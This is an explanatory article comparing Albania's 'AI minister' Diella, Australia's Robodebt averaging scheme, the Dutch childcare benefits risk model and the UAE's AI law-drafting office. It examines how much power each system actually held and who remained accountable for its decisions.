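Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI and still runs it. The new "minister" got no building, staff or budget of its own (ABC Color, *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo*, 2026).

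A week after the announcement, the government played a video in parliament in which Diella's avatar, a woman in traditional dress, said "I may not be human, but I am constitutional". Opposition members banged on their desks, and the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). Artan Fuga, a professor of communications, argued in DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) that Rama had got the opposition to debate an avatar instead of that year's election result, which they disputed.

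### Diella's legal status

Albania's constitution requires every cabinet member to be human. The president's decree appointing the cabinet did not list Diella among the ministers. It made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister".

Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down this arrangement. The court rejected their request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons a month later. It did not rule on the merits, according to 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026). The judges held that the disputed wording applied to one person, the prime minister, so it was not a general rule they could review in the abstract. They also found that the members had not shown interference with any of their own powers.

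The judges described Diella, the government's AI minister, as an AI platform that has no legal personality and cannot act independently. They found nothing in the decrees that made it a member of the cabinet, so the constitutional requirements for ministers did not apply. The government won its case partly for this reason.

Two judges dissented because they thought the court should have ruled on the merits. They argued that a minister must be a person who can take political and legal responsibility, and that calling software a minister is more than a matter of image.

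The majority also set limits on any future use of AI in public administration. Using a technological tool cannot create or transfer a public power, and the official who holds the power remains responsible for what the tool does. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) adds that officials must be able to suspend a system if someone may have manipulated its data. These limits are sensible, but nobody has yet had to apply them to an AI that evaluates bids.

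### What Diella does

Diella helps people get documents. With version 4.0, released in autumn 2026, a person can describe what they need in ordinary language, and the software finds the right service and helps prepare the paperwork. 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reports government figures of more than 3 million interactions and 160,000 officially sealed documents since January 2025. The service may well save people a lot of time, but issuing a certificate to someone who is entitled to it involves little judgement.

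A year after the appointment, Diella's role in tenders was still unclear. Reida Kashta, who heads the Public Procurement Agency, told the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network that the project was still in development and that officials had only just finished drafting the technical specifications. Ilir Kristaqi, a digital expert in Tirana, told the news agency EFE that Diella was a standard electronic service with a human face and name.

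A different AI system may eventually handle tenders. Brojka (2026), in *AI in Public Procurement in Albania*, a paper for the European Movement Albania, understood that AKSHI would buy one for the purpose. She lists four uses of AI that amendments to the procurement law have allowed for since 2024: helping to draft tender documents, supporting digital auctions and similar purchasing systems, pausing or restarting a tender when someone complains, and monitoring contracts. None of these gives AI a general power to choose the winner.

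In November 2026 Rama presented a new model in which one central body buys for many parts of government. In his speech, published in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, he said the government was ready to start building the electronic system. Diella is to collect companies' paperwork from more than 40 public registers, which companies now have to do themselves. It is also to oversee the drafting of specifications and the evaluation of bids. According to the agency's summary, people will still make the decisions.

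Rama also announced a second AI system, Gjoni, which will work with Diella on particular parts of procurement. According to the news site Albeu, he said people will be able to check the whole process by hand, "contrary to what was said at the beginning". The Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike* reports that the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, hopes to bring AI into procurement by autumn 2027. That would be two years after Diella's appointment, and the AI would have a smaller role than Rama first promised.

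The smaller role is an improvement in one respect, because a company that loses can look for a mistake and appeal. But it weakens the original promise, because companies can still bribe officials if they choose the winners.

EUISS points out that even if people make the final decision, an AI that sorts and ranks information makes many small decisions before an official sees anything. If Diella ranks 40 bids and the official reads only the first five, the ranking has eliminated the other 35.

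### The corruption case at AKSHI

Prosecutors accuse former AKSHI head Mirlinda Karçanaj and her deputy of rigging tenders for a criminal group. IntelliNews, summarising an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, says the alleged kickbacks included cash hidden in wine boxes. Prosecutors also suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped in 2025 and threatened with death unless he withdrew his appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders.

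The authorities have seized assets worth about €40 million. The High Court replaced Karçanaj's house arrest with a duty to report to the police twice a month and a ban on leaving the country, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK*. Prosecutors were still investigating in November 2026. The suspect tenders do not include Diella's development, and there is no sign that anyone misused Diella.

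The allegations still matter for Rama's promise because they describe methods that software for comparing bids would not stop. The software can't assess a bid from a company whose owner was frightened out of bidding, and if officials write the requirements to suit one bidder, it will favour that bidder even when it works correctly. It might flag suspiciously narrow requirements or the same rivals repeatedly withdrawing, but someone honest would then have to act on the warning.

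Brojka also warns that an AI trained on past tenders may learn to favour companies that won some of them through bribery. She recommends removing tenders with known corruption problems from the training data, but that would leave in those whose corruption was never detected.

Albania may have made more progress by ordinary means, without an AI minister. Rama said in his speech that the share of government contracts awarded by direct negotiation, without competition, fell from 31% in 2012 to only 2.4% last year. These are his own figures, and they do not show how many of the competitive tenders were honest, because a rigged tender still counts as competitive.

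### Robodebt's averaging error

Australia's government introduced what became known as Robodebt in its 2015 budget as a way to save money, not as a plan for a machine to govern. The scheme used simple arithmetic rather than advanced AI to look for people who had been overpaid welfare.

Unemployment benefit in Australia depends on what a person earns in each two-week period, but the tax office's records showed what employers had paid people over longer periods, often a whole year. Robodebt's software compared those records with the earnings people had reported to Centrelink, the welfare agency. If the figures did not match, the software sent the person a request to explain the difference. If the person did not reply, or could not find payslips that were sometimes years old, the software spread the annual income evenly over 26 two-week periods and calculated a debt from the average.

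Suppose a woman earned A$1,600 a fortnight for the first half of the year, or A$20,800 in total. She then lost her job, earned nothing for the other 13 fortnights and correctly claimed the full benefit of about A$528 for each of them, so she owes nothing.

Robodebt's average gives her an income of A$800 in every fortnight, including those when she had none. Under the main income test of the period, a single person's benefit fell by an amount $r$ that depended on fortnightly income $y$, in Australian dollars:

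$$r(y)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } y\le 104\\ 0.5\,(y-104) & \text{if } 104<y\le 254\\ 75+0.6\,(y-254) & \text{if } y>254\end{cases}$$

For a fortnightly income of A$800, the reduction is 75 + 0.6 × 546, or about A$403. Over 13 fortnights, the software would calculate an overpayment of A$5,234, and she would be asked to repay about three-quarters of the benefit she had been entitled to.

These errors do not cancel out across the population, because people usually claim unemployment benefit when they are earning less than in the rest of the year, and an annual average then overstates their income at the time. The method is accurate for someone whose income never changes, but the benefit is largely for people whose income has just fallen.

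Before Robodebt, staff investigated about 20,000 cases a year and could ask employers for payroll records. The automated system could start about 20,000 a week, partly because the government had passed the work of checking to the people it suspected.

### The debts and the Royal Commission

The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, shortly before it conceded in the Federal Court that one such debt was unlawful. In May 2020 it promised to refund 470,000 debts. The Federal Court approved a settlement with the scheme's victims in 2021, and the judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected A$751 million of this from about 381,000 of them, an average of nearly A$2,000 each.

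The settlement added A$112 million in compensation to the refunds and cancelled debts. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, after the victims' lawyers argued that evidence uncovered since the settlement showed officials had known the scheme was unlawful.

Much of that evidence came from a Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can make witnesses testify. Its head, the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Two mothers told the commission that their sons had killed themselves after being pursued for debts under the scheme.

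The commission found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging did not comply with the law, but that the proposal given to cabinet left out the warning. From 2017, members of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals ruled that debts based on averages had no legal basis. An appeal could have led to a ruling that bound the department in every case, but the department did not appeal and went on raising debts in the same way.

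Holmes also found that Scott Morrison, the minister responsible in 2015 and later prime minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejected this finding.

Robodebt also lost money. By the commission's figures, it saved about A$406 million and cost A$971 million, including the cost of undoing it.

Robodebt was a real case of one faulty rule applied consistently, and the software repeated the same mistake hundreds of thousands of times.

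### The Dutch risk model

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved a more sophisticated program. The tax authority, which paid the benefits, began using a self-learning risk model in 2013. Staff trained it on past applications that they had classed as correct or incorrect, and it gave each new application a score between 0 and 1. Officials then checked the applications with the highest scores.

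One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority ruled in 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory. A parent's right to the benefit did not depend on being Dutch, and officials could check whether someone lived in the country legally without using this input. The regulator also found that in 2018 the tax office still held records of the second nationality of 1.4 million Dutch citizens, which it should have deleted years earlier. In December 2021 the regulator fined the tax office €2.75 million.

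A self-learning model can make this sort of discrimination worse. Suppose two groups of 1,000 parents each make mistakes in 10% of their applications. Officials check 300 applications from the first group and find 30 mistakes, and check 100 from the second and find 10. A model that learns from the number of mistakes found, without allowing for the number of checks, will rate the first group as three times as risky. Officials guided by those ratings will then check that group even more often.

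Even a good risk score is weak evidence against an individual. Suppose 2% of 100,000 applicants are committing fraud, and a model flags 80% of them but only 5% of honest applicants. It flags 1,600 fraudsters and 4,900 honest people, so about three-quarters of the people it flags are innocent. That is acceptable if an official then checks each case fairly. *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) found that the Dutch official received no explanation for a high score. The official therefore had little idea what to look for or how to recognise a false alarm.

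### How a check became a financial disaster

The worst damage came after parents had been selected. For years the tax authority read the law as all or nothing. For example, a family's childcare might cost €12,000, of which the benefit covered €10,000 and the parents owed €2,000. If the parents could prove that they had paid only €1,800, the tax authority could demand the whole €10,000 back. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019.

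The tax authority also stopped payments before proving anything and refused ordinary repayment plans to many parents it labelled deliberate or grossly negligent offenders. Some families ended up owing tens of thousands of euros.

Many parents got into this position without the risk model's involvement. In one of the first cases to become public, investigators suspected a childminding agency of fraud in 2014 and stopped the benefits of about 300 parents who used it. People made that decision about the whole group. Removing the model would therefore have prevented some of the discrimination but not the scandal.

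Early estimates were that about 26,000 parents had been wrongly accused. By 2025 nearly 70,000 people had applied for compensation, and officials had recognised more than 40,000 of them as victims. A parliamentary committee reported in December 2020 that the parents had suffered an "unprecedented injustice", for which it also blamed parliament and the courts. Prime Minister Mark Rutte and his cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021. His party won the election two months later, and he led the next government.

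Brojka cites Dutch benefit systems as cases in which officials could work out how an AI had reached its results, explain the discrimination to the public and remove the system. Albania should want that ability too. But in the childcare scandal, explanations came only after years of pressure from parents, journalists and a few members of parliament, which suggests that being able to inspect a system does little good until somebody with power decides to do it.

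### Writing laws with AI

In April 2025 the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates approved a plan closer to what Harari and other writers have imagined, a Regulatory Intelligence Office that will use AI to help draft and amend laws. The system is meant to connect legislation with court rulings and public services, track the effects of laws on the economy and society, and suggest changes. The prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, expected it to make lawmaking up to 70% faster. Two months later he said an AI system would become an advisory member of the cabinet in January 2026.

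The government set the 70% figure as a target before it had results. Drafting with AI also does not change who holds legal power, since the country's rulers still approve the laws and no elected parliament can block them.

Albania must bring its laws into line with thousands of pages of EU law before it can join, and it has a less famous project to use AI for this. EUISS reports that AKSHI opened a €2.6 million tender for the AI in 2023, and that Rama arranged to use ChatGPT. Brojka complains that the government introduced it without much public scrutiny. A mistranslated clause that nobody notices could affect far more people than anything Diella has done as a minister, although parliament still has to pass the law.

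### Who decides when nobody steps in

A system's title is a poor guide to its power. It is more useful to ask what happens if no official intervenes:

| System | What the government announced | What happened, or would happen, without further human action |
|---|---|---|
| Diella | An AI minister to award all public tenders | Nobody wins the contract |
| Robodebt | A budget measure to recover overpaid welfare | The person owes a debt based on average income |
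| Dutch risk model | A way to choose applications for checking | The application waits for an official |
| UAE's law-drafting system | AI to draft and amend laws | The draft does not become law |

Of the four systems, only Robodebt could impose a loss on someone if people did nothing, and it was the least intelligent. The Dutch model had less formal power, but officials and courts treated people under suspicion so harshly that being selected was itself dangerous. Diella had the grandest title but no power over contracts. One benefit of the publicity around Diella was that opposition politicians, journalists and judges all asked, before the software had decided anything, who would be responsible. Australians got a clear answer about Robodebt only after the government had collected hundreds of millions of dollars through it.

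The harm in Australia and the Netherlands began when officials chose an unlawful way to calculate income, used nationality as a sign of risk and made people prove that they had done nothing wrong. Software is partly to blame because it applied those choices faster than clerks could have.

More capable AI might have prevented some of the damage. Today's models could detect from a claimant's payslips that she had stopped work in December. But lawyers and tribunal members had already told the Australian government that averaging was unlawful, and it carried on, so it could have ignored an accurate warning from a machine just as easily.

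These cases show that a government can give software real power without having advanced AI or telling voters. They can't be used to estimate how often automation in government goes wrong, because governments rarely hold inquiries into systems that work.
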